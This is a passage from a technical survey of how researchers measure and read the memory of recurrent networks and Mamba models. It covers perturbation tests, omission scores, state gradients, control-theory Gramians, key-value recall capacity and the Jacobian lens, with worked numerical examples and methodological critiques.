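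Yarden and colleagues conclude that without the marker Mamba fails to store the entry properly. The probe alone cannot establish this, because a linear probe cannot look up the requested name and would fail even if the state contained every name with its profession. They treat probe accuracy as a correlation for a related reason, so they also intervened on Mamba's selection gates, which control how strongly each token changes the state. For the ten digits of the requested phone number, they replaced the gate values in the unmarked prompt with those from the marked one. Accuracy rose nearly to the level of the marked prompt, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level of the unmarked one. Multiplying the original gate values for those ten digits by a constant brought accuracy close to 100%.

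## Measuring how a word changes the later state

A researcher can find out what a network remembers by changing one word or character of the input, running the network again and measuring how far the later states move. Unlike probing, this requires no labels, no trained decoder and no advance decision about what to look for. Both states come from the same layer of the same network, so they share coordinates, and the distance or cosine between them is meaningful. Reordering the units or reversing their signs in both states changes neither measure.

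### The effect of one typo

In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hermans and Schrauwen (2013) trained three networks of tanh units to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. One had a single layer of 2,119 units. The other two had five layers of about 700 units each, with every layer feeding the output directly in one network and only the top layer doing so in the other. All three had about 4.9 million weights.

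Hermans and Schrauwen gave each network two copies of a text. After 100 characters, they replaced one character in the second copy with a random one, then measured the Euclidean distance between the two hidden states from that character onward. They divided each distance by the first one, so every curve started at 1, and averaged the results over 50,000 instances.

When every layer fed the output, the typo's effect faded quickly in the three lower layers and lasted long only in the top two. When only the top layer fed the output, the effect lasted about equally long in the top three layers. Hermans and Schrauwen attribute this second result to their training method, which added layers one at a time, so each middle layer had once been the top layer. The layers differed much less in an untrained network, so the differences are mostly learned and not a direct result of stacking layers.

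In the single-layer network, the effect faded faster at first, but a trace remained for a long time. Such a trace may not affect the predictions, so Hermans and Schrauwen ran a second test that measured prediction error instead. They replaced the first 100 characters with text from elsewhere, switched back to the original text, and recorded how much worse the predictions were than with the original beginning. Both five-layer networks took longer to recover than the single-layer one, which suggests that they use a longer context.

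An average over random typos can also hide long memories for particular characters. In one example, the top layer's score for a closing parenthesis stayed high throughout a 296-character parenthetical phrase, although the training sequences were only 250 characters long. Few random typos add or remove a parenthesis, so the average curve can fall quickly even if the network retains information about parentheses for a long time.

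### Omission scores

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, delete a word instead of altering a character. The omission score of word i in a sentence S is

omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h_end(S), h_end(S without word i))

where h_end is the hidden state at the end of the sentence. For example, comparing the final states for "the black dog is running" and "the dog is running" gives the score of "black". A score of 0 means that the final state still points in the same direction.

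Kádár and colleagues applied the score to GRUs trained on image captions. A "visual" network read a caption and predicted a vector describing the image, while a "textual" network predicted the next word. The two networks shared one table of word embeddings. They also trained a separate language model, and a model that adds up the word embeddings and so ignores word order.

In the visual network, removing nouns had the largest effect, followed by adjectives and then verbs. Without "baby", the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open" retrieved a picture of a man lying on a bed. The textual network responded more evenly to all kinds of words and was relatively more sensitive to determiners, pronouns and prepositions. Both networks used the same embeddings, so the difference must come from how they processed them.

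Kádár and colleagues used linear regressions to predict the score and see how much of it depends on the word itself. The table gives the share of variance that each regression explained in captions it was not fitted to.

| Network | Word alone | Word and position | Word and grammatical role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of embeddings | 65.4% | 66.1% | 67.0% |
| Language model | 35.8% | 58.6% | 41.5% |
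| Textual | 36.4% | 70.3% | 45.1% |
| Visual | 49.0% | 50.6% | 51.5% |

Position matters most in the two networks that predict the next word. They depend heavily on recent words, and the score uses the state at the end of the sentence. In the visual network, grammatical role matters slightly more than position. For example, "dog" and "baby" had a large effect as the subject of a caption but a small one as the second of two nouns joined by "and".

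The first row shows that context can affect the score even without a recurrent memory. A word adds the same vector to the sum of embeddings wherever it occurs, yet the word alone explains only 65.4% of the variance. This is because removing a word changes the sum's direction less when the sentence is long or the other embeddings point in a similar direction. The unexplained variance in a GRU is therefore only partly evidence of memory.

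The cosine also ignores changes in the length of the state vector. If a deletion changes the final state from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.2), every unit loses half its activity but the omission score is 0. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, such as "a sits on a bed", so part of the score may be the network's response to unusual input. Replacing the word with another of the same kind would reduce this effect.

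### State gradients

Deletions test one word at a time. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, used derivatives to measure the effect of small changes in every direction of the embedding space at once. For a delay of τ steps, they computed the Jacobian

G_(t,τ) = ∂c_t / ∂x_(t−τ)

Here c_t is the cell state of an LSTM and x_(t−τ) is the embedding it read τ steps earlier. When the network reaches the last word of "the cat lies on the mat", delay 0 refers to "mat" and delay 1 to the second "the". The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which cell i changes with coordinate j of x_(t−τ), so the matrix has one row per cell and one column per embedding coordinate. The 2018 paper gives these dimensions in reverse, which does not fit its own formulas, and a later paper by the same group corrects the error.

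Verwimp and colleagues averaged these matrices over all positions in a text and applied singular value decomposition to the average:

Ḡ_τ = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The vectors v_1, v_2, ... are perpendicular unit vectors in the embedding space, and the u vectors are the corresponding directions in the cell state. A small step along v_1 moves the cell state along u_1 by σ_1 times the size of the step. The singular values σ are in descending order, so a small step along v_1 changes the cell state more than a step of the same size in any other direction.

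Suppose an LSTM has two cells and two embedding coordinates, and Ḡ_τ has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.4, −0.3). Its singular values are 2 and 0.5, with v_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and v_2 = (0.8, −0.6). Moving the embedding by 0.1 along v_1, a step of (0.06, 0.08), changes the cell state by (0.2, 0). A step of the same size along v_2 changes it by only (0, 0.05). The largest singular value is 2/2.5, or 80%, of the sum of the singular values. Verwimp and colleagues call a memory more selective when this share is higher.

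They also measured how well the cell state preserves a specific property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. They subtracted the average embedding of plural nouns from that of singular nouns and scaled the result to length 1, giving a vector d. The relative memory of the property is

m = ‖Ḡ_τ d‖ / σ_1

In the example, if d is (1, 0), then Ḡ_τ d is (1.2, 0.4). This vector has a length of about 1.26, so m is 0.63. The relative memory is 1 for a property that coincides with v_1 and 0.25 for one that coincides with v_2.

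Relative memory can stay high while the effect of a change shrinks. If the singular values in the example fall to 0.4 and 0.02 at a longer delay and the directions stay the same, a change along d has less than a fifth of its former effect. But m only falls from 0.63 to 0.60, because σ_1 has fallen too. Relative memory compares properties at one delay, so σ_1 is also needed to show how long a property lasts.

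### What the LSTM remembered

Verwimp and colleagues trained an LSTM with 64-dimensional embeddings and one layer of 256 cells on the Penn Treebank. It reached a test perplexity of 78.8. A version they trained with fixed word2vec embeddings, learned from 110 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, reached 83.0.

In the first model, the largest singular value fell sharply over about five words, but some influence remained after more than 20. The influence also became less evenly spread across the 64 directions. At a delay of 29 words, the top direction held 16% of the total, about ten times an equal share. With the pretrained embeddings, it held 50%.

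The effect also depended on the kind of word. At delay 0, pronouns had the largest singular value (1.95), followed by nouns (1.66), verbs (1.65) and adjectives (1.57). Adverbs, conjunctions and prepositions had 1.44. The difference between singular and plural had a slightly higher relative memory than the difference between common and proper nouns at delay 0, but a lower one at every other delay.

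Several of these results changed in the follow-up, *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models* (2020), by Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq. It reports that a preprocessing bug had put two end-of-sentence symbols after each sentence. The second is trivial to predict, so the original perplexities were too low. With the bug fixed and the other settings unchanged, the first model's perplexity is 95.9 instead of 78.8. The model was therefore weaker than first reported, but this doesn't invalidate the gradients.

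### The scale of the embeddings

A more serious problem is that the singular values depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the embedding table. If we replace every embedding x with R x and multiply the input weights on the right by R⁻¹, the cell states stay the same but Ḡ_τ becomes Ḡ_τ R⁻¹. Doubling every embedding therefore halves the singular values, though a rotation leaves them unchanged.

Stretching one coordinate can also change which direction appears best remembered. In the two-by-two example, stretching the second coordinate fourfold turns the rows into (1.2, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.075). The singular values become about 1.32 and 0.19, and the top direction changes from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.96, 0.28), which lies mostly along the first coordinate.

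The 2020 paper solves this by rescaling the embeddings to have equal variance in every direction. If C is the covariance matrix of the embedding table and D is a matrix with D Dᵀ = C, the normalised Jacobian is Ḡ_τ D. Applying an invertible map R to the embeddings changes D to R D, up to a rotation, and this R cancels the R⁻¹ in the Jacobian. The normalised singular values are therefore the same for every equivalent choice of embeddings. They still depend on the vocabulary, because rare and common words count equally in C.

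With this correction, nouns and verbs had the strongest influence on the cell state, ahead of adjectives, adverbs and pronouns. The original finding that pronouns had the most influence therefore seems to depend on the scale of the embeddings, although the follow-up also used training sequences of 200 words instead of 50.

The result for pretrained embeddings reversed as well. Before normalisation, their largest singular value at delay 0 was 0.55, compared with 2.66 for the jointly trained ones. After normalisation, the pretrained embeddings had the larger and longer-lasting influence. Their memory was also less selective, the opposite of the first paper's result, where the shares were 50% and 16%. Normalisation affects these shares less than the singular values, so the longer training sequences may have contributed to this reversal.

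Among the noun properties in the follow-up, possessive endings, as in "Japan's", had the highest relative memory at delay 0, almost 0.8, and the singular/plural distinction had the lowest. The singular/plural average covers all nouns, including objects, whose number seldom affects a later word. Its low value therefore may not conflict with Giulianelli and colleagues' evidence that an LSTM carries the subject's number forward to the verb.

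### Testing the method on a known memory

Verwimp and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial language in which they knew how long the network had to remember each symbol. A text might begin with A, then fifteen Bs, then C, then fifteen As, then D, then fifteen Cs. Each single symbol is random, and the network needs it again 16 steps later to predict the next run. The LSTM learned this almost perfectly.

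The singular values for these single symbols fell at first, rose again as the network approached the point where it had to use the symbol, and dropped to a low level after 32 steps. A simple classifier could identify the symbol from the cell state until about the same point, and then its accuracy fell to just above chance. This agreement is good evidence that state gradients can track memory, at least in a simple task.

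Training also changed the gradients on real text. In an LSTM with random weights, σ_1 decayed exponentially, while in the trained model it was larger and decayed more slowly. In a simple recurrent network, a word had practically no influence after 20 more words, with σ_1 below 10⁻¹⁰. But that network had a test perplexity of 648.3, and its three training runs gave very different results. Ming and colleagues' simple network reached a perplexity of 119.9 on the same corpus, so failed training could explain much of the first network's short memory.

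### Opposite effects can cancel

Averaging the Jacobians, like averaging the responses in RNNVis, lets opposite effects in different contexts cancel. The LSTM equations make opposite effects likely. If a small change to a word lowers a forget gate by 0.1, a cell holding 2 loses 0.2, while a cell holding −2 gains 0.2. The fall over the first five words is therefore in the consistent part of a word's influence, and the total influence may last longer.

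Cancellation may also exaggerate the difference between common and rare words. In the 2020 paper, rare words had larger singular values than common ones and their influence generally lasted longer. Exponential curves fitted to σ_1 fell to 37% of their starting value after about 1.5 words for "the" and 9 words for "congressional". Verwimp and colleagues plausibly explain that words with more meaning should matter for longer, but "the" also occurs in far more contexts, so its average includes more opposite effects that can cancel.

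Averaging GᵀG instead of G would avoid this problem. For any direction d, dᵀGᵀG d is the squared length of the change in the cell state. Squared lengths are never negative, so they cannot cancel in the average. Comparing the two averages would also show how much of a word's effect depends on its context.

### Derivatives describe only small changes

Replacing one word with another moves the embedding a long way, so the derivative at the starting point can predict the effect poorly. It can make a unit look insensitive to a word that reverses its sign. For example, a tanh unit with an input of 3 has a slope of about 0.01, so the derivative predicts that lowering the input by 6 would reduce the activity by about 0.06. The activity actually falls from 0.995 to −0.995, a change of 1.99.

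An example of this may be Li and colleagues' sensitivity plot, in which "I hate the movie" seemed to have no effect on the sentiment. A researcher can check for it by replacing "cat" with "cats" and comparing the actual change in the cell state with the change the Jacobian predicts.

### Controllability and observability in Mamba

The derivatives are simpler in Mamba because no tanh comes between one recurrent state and the next. If the matrices are held fixed, changing a block's input x_k by any amount changes the state at a later step j by exactly A_j A_(j−1) … A_(k+1) B_k times that amount. Replacing a token also changes the matrices, and the formula leaves out that effect.

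Control theory, the mathematics of regulating systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, has two standard concepts for studying such a recurrence. Controllability is how strongly the inputs can move the state, and observability is how strongly the state affects the outputs. Observability depends on the derivatives of the output with respect to the state. Wang and Reid use these derivatives to read words from Mamba's memory.

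Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, first measured how much each input affects the final state of a Mamba model that classifies medical images. This effect shrank exponentially with distance, so nearly all the influence appeared in the corners of the image, where the model's scans start and end. They considered this an artefact because the classifier uses the average of all the outputs, not the final state. This is a good objection when studying the classifier, but their first measure is the relevant one for studying what the final state contains, and its emphasis on recent inputs may be correct.

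Their replacement adds up an input's effects on the current output and all later ones:

influence(k) = Σ_(j≥k) ‖C_j A_j … A_(k+1) B_k‖

The sum favours early inputs because more outputs follow them. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1 throughout, the last of 51 tokens scores 1 and the first scores almost 10, even though the network processes every token the same way and each token's effect decays at the same rate.

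This bias matters for *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), in which Mabrok and Zafari apply the score to three Mamba language models. Tokens in the prompt had higher scores than the tokens generated after them, with ratios of later to earlier scores between 0.75 and 0.97. Mabrok and Zafari take this as a sign that the prompt drives the output, but the number of terms in the sum could produce the same pattern. They also infer a bias towards recent tokens, since prompts with the important information at the end had a higher average score (282 against 254 in one model). These prompts contained different texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

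Average scores were higher in the larger models, and late layers scored 6 to 11 times as high as early ones. Mabrok and Zafari conclude that the score indicates a model's capacity. However, doubling C and D in a block of these models and halving the weights applied to its output would double the score without changing any prediction. A fair comparison between layers or models would have to include those weights. The evidence on kinds of words is also unclear. Mabrok and Zafari report in one place that content words had more influence than function words in all three models, and in another that this was true of only one.

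The algorithm printed in the paper differs from the formula in two ways. It takes the absolute value of every number before adding, so opposite effects cannot cancel and the score tends to overstate the real influence. It also leaves the step size Δ out of B, although Δ helps determine how strongly Mamba writes each token into its state. A token with almost no effect on the state could therefore have a high score.

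### Which directions of the state are in use

Controllability can also describe directions within the state instead of individual tokens. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses two matrices called Gramians. For a model with fixed A, B and C, they are

W_c = B Bᵀ + A B Bᵀ Aᵀ + A² B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)² + …

W_o = Cᵀ C + Aᵀ Cᵀ C A + (Aᵀ)² Cᵀ C A² + …

The controllability Gramian W_c is large in directions where inputs move the state strongly and their effect decays slowly. The observability Gramian W_o is large in directions where the state strongly affects current and future outputs. If the state is a single number, they are B²/(1 − A²) and C²/(1 − A²). With B = 1, W_c is about 5.3 if A is 0.9 and 1.3 if A is 0.5.

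Neither Gramian is meaningful alone, because the coordinates of the recurrent state are arbitrary. When the state is a single number, multiplying it by 10 multiplies W_c by 100 and divides W_o by 100, but their product and the outputs stay the same. For larger states, the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_c W_o, known as Hankel singular values, also don't depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* uses them to decide which directions to remove from the state.

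In a stricter, yes-or-no sense, a system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its state exactly. In *Observability conditions for neural state-space models*, Gracyk (2025) derives mathematical conditions for this, including one for Mamba, and ways to enforce them during training.

A trained Mamba model's matrices change at every token, so the formulas for the Gramians do not apply directly, and researchers estimate the Gramians from text. *GHOST* (2026) measures controllability by how much the state varies over a text and observability by the state's effect on the size of the current output. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) instead averages B_t B_tᵀ and C_t C_tᵀ over four passages of 1,024 tokens. These averages leave out how long the content lasts, but this matters less in Mamba-2 than elsewhere because all the directions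 within one head (a separate section of the state) decay at the same rate.

Both methods aim to make the state smaller, so they rank its directions by how much the model uses them, without identifying what they represent. Running the model on pairs of texts that differ in one word, as Hermans and Schrauwen did with typos, would show which of the heavily used directions respond to that word.

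## Reading the recurrent state of Mamba models as words

A researcher could train a probe to find out what the heavily used directions of a recurrent state represent, but the probe would test only for properties chosen in advance and might learn part of the task itself. Two studies from September 2026 translate Mamba's state into words without training a decoder. One multiplies the state by the model's weights, and the other by averages of the model's derivatives.

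### A memory task with known contents

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained small Mamba models on a task in which the researcher knows exactly what the state has to hold. The model reads a list of key-value pairs, such as A 6 B 3 C 7. The keys then reappear among random filler tokens, and the model must respond to each key with its value, such as 6 for the second A. Every sequence has new pairs, so the model cannot store them in its weights.

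Most of the analysis concerns a simplified Mamba with one layer and no gates, nonlinear functions or decay. Its state is a matrix h_t:

h_t = h_(t-1) + z_t B_tᵀ

output = h_t C_t

The vector z_t describes both the current token and the one before it, because a short convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens) combines them. B_t is a code for the previous token, and C_t is a code for the current one. When the model reads the 6 in "A 6", it adds the product of a vector for 6 and the code for A to the state. When A appears again, C_t is the code for A, and multiplying the state by it gives a sum of the stored vectors, each weighted by how well the code stored with it matches the code for A. If the codes have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the weight is close to 1 for the 6 and close to 0 for everything else.

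If the codes had one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, they would be exactly perpendicular, and the useful half of the state would be a table with a 1 at each stored pair and a 0 everywhere else. For a vocabulary of V words, that table needs V × V numbers. Real models have far fewer than V embedding coordinates (D) and state coordinates per channel (N), so the codes have to overlap. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the overlap can be small. In about a constant times log(V)/ε² dimensions, V vectors of roughly unit length can have pairwise dot products that are all below ε in size. Koren and colleagues compare the resulting state to a hash table, a data structure that computes an item's storage location from its key.

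### Recovering the stored pairs

In a trained model, the state looks like random numbers. Koren and colleagues turn it back into a table of words with the model's own matrices:

recovered table = Eᵀ P_out h_t S_C M

M combines the embedding table, the input projection and the convolution, and turns a pair of words into z_t. It has separate columns for the previous and the current token, and only those for the current token are needed here. S_C computes the code C_t from z_t. On the other side of the state, P_out converts the output into embedding coordinates, and the transposed embedding table Eᵀ turns those into a score for each word. Applying these maps to both sides of the state gives a matrix with one row for every possible value and one column for every possible key.

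A small example has three keys and three values, each with a code of only two numbers. Letters and digits have separate tables here.

| Code | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 3 |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | B | 6 |
| (−0.5, −0.87) | C | 7 |

The model stores the pairs A 6, B 3 and C 7 by multiplying each value's code by its key's code and adding the three products. The state is then a matrix with the rows (−0.75, 1.30) and (1.30, 0.75). None of these four numbers belongs to a particular pair. To look up A, we multiply the state by (1, 0), which gives (−0.75, 1.30). The dot product of this vector with the code for 6 is 1.5, and with the codes for 3 and 7 it is −0.75, so the lookup returns 6. Looking up B and C in the same way recovers their values.

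| Value | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 7 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

The highest score in every column is at the correct value. The scores of −0.75 come from overlap between the codes and would be 0 in the ideal table. Koren and colleagues inspected trained models and found that the recovered table also closely resembled the ideal one.

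The choice of coordinates does not affect this result. If we rotate the codes for the three letters by 90 degrees, the rows of the state become (−1.30, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1.30). The code for A is now (0, 1), and multiplying the new state by it again gives (−0.75, 1.30). The same holds for any invertible change of the state's coordinates, because S_C changes by the inverse and the two changes cancel in the formula.

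They cancel because the formula computes the answer from the query in the same way the network does. In the simplified model, the column for A contains the scores the network would produce if A were the next query, apart from what that token adds to the state. This makes the table easy to interpret but weaker as evidence of a mechanism. In any model of this form with perfect recall, the highest score in each stored key's column must be at the correct answer, so the table largely restates the model's accuracy.

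Koren and colleagues have better evidence for the mechanism. They multiplied the weights into two matrices, one for how the network compares tokens and one for what it outputs, neither of which depends on the choice of coordinates. In trained linear models, the first matrix was almost zero except where it compared the current token with the first token of a stored pair. The second was almost zero except where it passed on the second token of the pair. A model could be highly accurate without this pattern, so the pattern supports the mechanism more directly than accuracy does.

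### How many pairs fit in the state

Because the codes overlap, each stored pair adds some noise to the retrieval of the others. For a list of F pairs, Koren and colleagues derive the probability of correct recall as approximately

p = Φ(√(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 log V))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant a is 1 if the model gets a single query right after the list and about 5/4 if it gets several among filler tokens. The first square root is the correct word's score divided by the typical size of the noise. The second is roughly the largest of V random noise values in the same units, which the correct word's score must exceed.

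Suppose the vocabulary has 1,024 words and the list has 16 pairs with several queries. With N = 16 and D = 32, the formula gives a recall probability of about 52%. Doubling both N and D raises it to more than 99%. Increasing N alone eventually stops helping, because the first square root cannot exceed √D.

For long lists, the product ND must grow in proportion to F log V. It doubles when the number of pairs F doubles, but increasing the vocabulary size V from a thousand words to a million also only about doubles it. No recurrent model with a fixed-size state can improve on this rate, because storing one of V/2 possible values for each of F keys takes F log₂(V/2) bits and each number in the state has limited precision.

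An earlier construction reserved a separate state coordinate for every key. Trained models need fewer coordinates. A trained model with N = 32 and D = 64 achieved perfect recall in a task with 512 possible keys.

### Checks in trained models

Koren and colleagues trained models with many combinations of N and D, and the accuracy of the linear ones closely followed the formula. The complete Mamba, with its gates and nonlinear functions, followed a curve of the same shape, but the researchers had to halve the value of a to make it fit, so the theory did not predict the full model's capacity. They reported the best of three to five training runs for each size, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can store but overstates what a typical run learns.

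In tests with up to 50,000 words and sequences of up to 4,000 tokens, the effect of vocabulary size was 1.18 to 1.56 times as strong as the formula predicted. The formula predicted the effect of depth more accurately. Accuracy depended on N times the number of layers, and was about 38% for one layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3.

A one-layer Mamba still recalled lists of 16 key-value pairs with perfect accuracy without its decay, gate and activation function, and with a convolution spanning only two tokens. Without the convolution, accuracy fell to 0.06, or about one in sixteen, which is what guessing among the values in the list would achieve. The model had apparently kept the values but lost the link between each value and its key.

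The simplified update also has a weakness, because it can only add to the state. When a key appeared several times with different values, a one-layer linear model that had to return the latest did no better than guessing among them. Two-layer models could solve the problem. Koren and colleagues explain that the first layer can look up the old value, so that the second can write the difference between old and new.

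They also gave lists of random letter strings and numbers to pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model did best, but accuracy did not consistently improve with size among the smaller ones. The decline with list length is consistent with a limited memory, but many other mechanisms would also produce it. The inversion formula is exact only for the simplified model, and reading the state of an ordinary language model requires an approximation.

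### The Jacobian lens

In a pretrained Mamba, gates, nonlinear functions and dozens of later blocks come between a state and the predicted word. The Jacobian lens replaces all of them with one matrix of average derivatives. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). If r_t is the residual stream at some block and r_final is the residual stream after the last block, summed over token positions, then

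J = average of ∂r_final / ∂r_t

word scores = U norm(J r_t)

Here norm is the model's final normalising step and U is its output matrix. A change at position t can affect only the current and later positions, so the lens includes words the model might produce later as well as the next one. A derivative from one text reflects what the model is doing at that point in the text. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects they share. Wang and Reid average over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

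The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that on problems with several steps, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps, because it is trained to match the model's final prediction.

Wang and Reid extended the method to Mamba by also averaging the derivatives of r_final with respect to the recurrent state s_t. A state affects the output at its own position and, through the next state, at all later ones. The derivative g_t is therefore a sum that the researchers compute backwards from the end of the text:

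g_t = (effect through the current output) + g_(t+1) A_(t+1)

Mamba computes A, B and C from the block's input, which does not depend on that block's state. Holding them fixed in this calculation therefore introduces no error, unlike in Mabrok and Zafari's measure of a token's influence.

Both lenses produce a vector in the coordinates of the final residual stream, so a state and a residual vector can be compared directly even though their dimensions differ. If the state's coordinates change from s to P s, its lens changes from J to J P⁻¹, and the resulting words stay the same. Wang and Reid can also add the two output vectors into a joint reading, after scaling each to length 1 so that the longer one does not dominate.

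Averaging loses information, as the three-letter example shows. In that example, the output is the state multiplied by the code of the query, so the average derivative contains the average code. If A, B and C are equally common as queries, their average code is (0, 0), and the lens reads nothing from a state that contains all three pairs. If the average is not zero, the lens can list stored values but cannot show which key each one belongs to.

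The derivatives in real models vary a great deal between contexts. Wang and Reid computed these matrices for Mamba-2's residual stream at 200 positions in other texts. The average cosine between two of them was 0.03 at the first block, 0.16 halfway through the model and 0.54 near the end. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored it, particularly in early blocks.

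### Intermediate concepts in Mamba-2

To test the lens, Wang and Reid used six sets of problems in which the model has to work out an intermediate concept to reach its answer. For (3 + 4) × 2, for instance, that concept would be 7. They recorded the concept's best rank in the vocabulary over 63 of Mamba-2's 64 blocks and converted it into a score. For a single concept, the score is 1 at rank 1, about 0.5 at rank 10 and 0 beyond rank 100.

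As a control, they shuffled the state's numbers in a fixed order before applying the lens. This keeps the values and the lens matrix the same but multiplies each number by the wrong column.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Joint | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
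| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state scored higher than the residual stream on all six tasks. The shuffled state scored low, so the lens does not find these words in just any set of numbers. On multihop questions, reading the state and the residual stream together was clearly better than reading either alone, so the two must contain partly different information. Adding a shuffled state to the residual reading lowered its score from 0.475 to 0.431.

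Shuffling is a weak control, though, because it destroys everything in the state, including the information that the prompt is about arithmetic. A lens that returned small numbers for every arithmetic prompt would easily score better on the real states than on the shuffled ones. Using the state from a different arithmetic prompt as the control would be a stricter test of whether the lens finds each problem's particular number.

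The residual stream's scores also depend on the lens. On order of operations, the tuned lens reached 0.666 and the logit lens 0.647, compared with 0.460 for the Jacobian lens. The state's advantage is therefore 0.129 over the tuned lens, instead of 0.335 over the Jacobian lens. On multihop questions, the Jacobian lens scored highest of the three, so the comparison there is fair.

The lens's advantage over simpler methods also varies between models. It beat the logit lens on all six tasks in Pythia, a transformer of similar size, but on only one in the residual stream of the hybrid model Nemotron 3.5. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, although the post's version of the lens used at most 150 texts.

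In the other Mamba models, the state did better than the residual stream on four or five of the six tasks. This count is slightly biased towards the state, because Wang and Reid used the better of two versions of the state lens for each task.

### Seattle, May and a list of 80 words

The lens can also show how long a concept stays readable. One prompt concerns what lies across the northern border of the US state with the Space Needle. It never mentions Seattle, but at block 28 the state lens ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 at every block over the words "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end of the prompt.

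We would expect this from the architecture, since the recurrent state carries old content forward while each token has its own residual vector. It doesn't show that Mamba-2 used Seattle to answer the question. Knowing that the U.S. state in question, Washington, borders Canada is enough to answer it, so Seattle may be only an association.

On another prompt, by contrast, "May" never entered the state's top 100 at any block, though Mamba-2 correctly gave 5 as the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" did become prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt. The model may have worked out the month only when it needed it, in which case no state had to carry it forward. Or the lens may have missed it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes a similar failure in Ouro, a transformer that applies the same layers four times.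 The concept "Italy" was present before and after the boundary between two loops, but the lens could not carry it across.

Both prompts were hand-picked. For a broader test, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 countries, first names, surnames and cities. At each comma, they counted how many of the earlier words were among the lens's top five at any block. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1's state, 6.7 for Mamba-2's state and 2.1 for Pythia's residual stream.

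The comparison with Pythia is weak evidence of which model retains more information, because the test excludes the transformer's attention cache. Comparing the residual stream with the state within each Mamba model is more informative. The residual streams of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 added at most about 0.8 and 0.5 words to the count, respectively, far fewer than their states contained.

These counts are not estimates of total memory, because they depend heavily on how many blocks the lens reads and also on the counting method. Each block gives five more chances to find a word. Reading all 63 blocks instead of a sparse selection raised Mamba-1's count from 0.3 to 7.5, and going from 23 blocks to 63 raised Mamba-2's from 3.1 to 6.7. When Wang and Reid instead approximated each translated state as a sum of up to 25 word vectors, they found about 18.6 list words in Mamba-2.

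Some matches may also come from the topic of the list rather than its exact words. A state that represented only "names of countries" could put several common countries in the top five, some of which would be on the list. Counting countries and names that were not on the list would show how often this happens.

### Changing a word in the state

The lens also gives each word a direction in the state, along which a small change raises that word's average score the most. Wang and Reid used these directions to replace one concept with another. If a is the direction of the original word and b that of the new one, both with length 1, their sign-guarded steering changes a vector x to

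x + |x · a| (b − a)

The absolute value ensures that the edit always moves towards the new word. If a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1) and x is (−2, 1), the sign-guarded edit gives (−4, 3), which raises the coordinate of the new word from 1 to 3. Without the absolute value, the edit would give (0, −1). The coordinate exchange that Anthropic's researchers used on transformers swaps the two numbers and gives (1, −2). Both alternatives move the vector away from the new word.

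In the main test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country. The new word had to be outside the model's top ten before the edit, and the edit succeeded if the word entered the top five. Wang and Reid applied the edits in the middle half of the blocks, at every position of the prompt. The table gives the number of successes in 335 trials with Mamba-2.

| What the edit changed | Coordinate exchange | Sign-guarded steering |
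|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 120 | 291 |
| State | 1 | 258 |
| Both | 114 | 333 |

The direction of the edit was essential. Random state edits of the same size never succeeded in three runs, and neither did reversing the sign-guarded edit. The comparison with coordinate exchange is less clear, because the two methods make changes of different sizes and repeated sign-guarded edits can build up in the state. When Wang and Reid limited each state edit to a small fixed size, the new word rose in rank in 332 trials but reached the top five in only 49.

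They also tested whether a word placed in the state remains available later. They added the direction of a word such as "lightning" to the state while the model read a question about whether it detected an injected thought. They then supplied the start of an answer claiming that the model had detected one, and checked whether the inserted word came next. It did in 93 of 99 trials with Nemotron and 49 of 101 with Mamba-3, but in only 4 of 99 with Mamba-2 and none with Mamba-1. Because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, the test shows only that the word remained available and doesn't establish that the models noticed the change.

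### Readable, influential and correctly used

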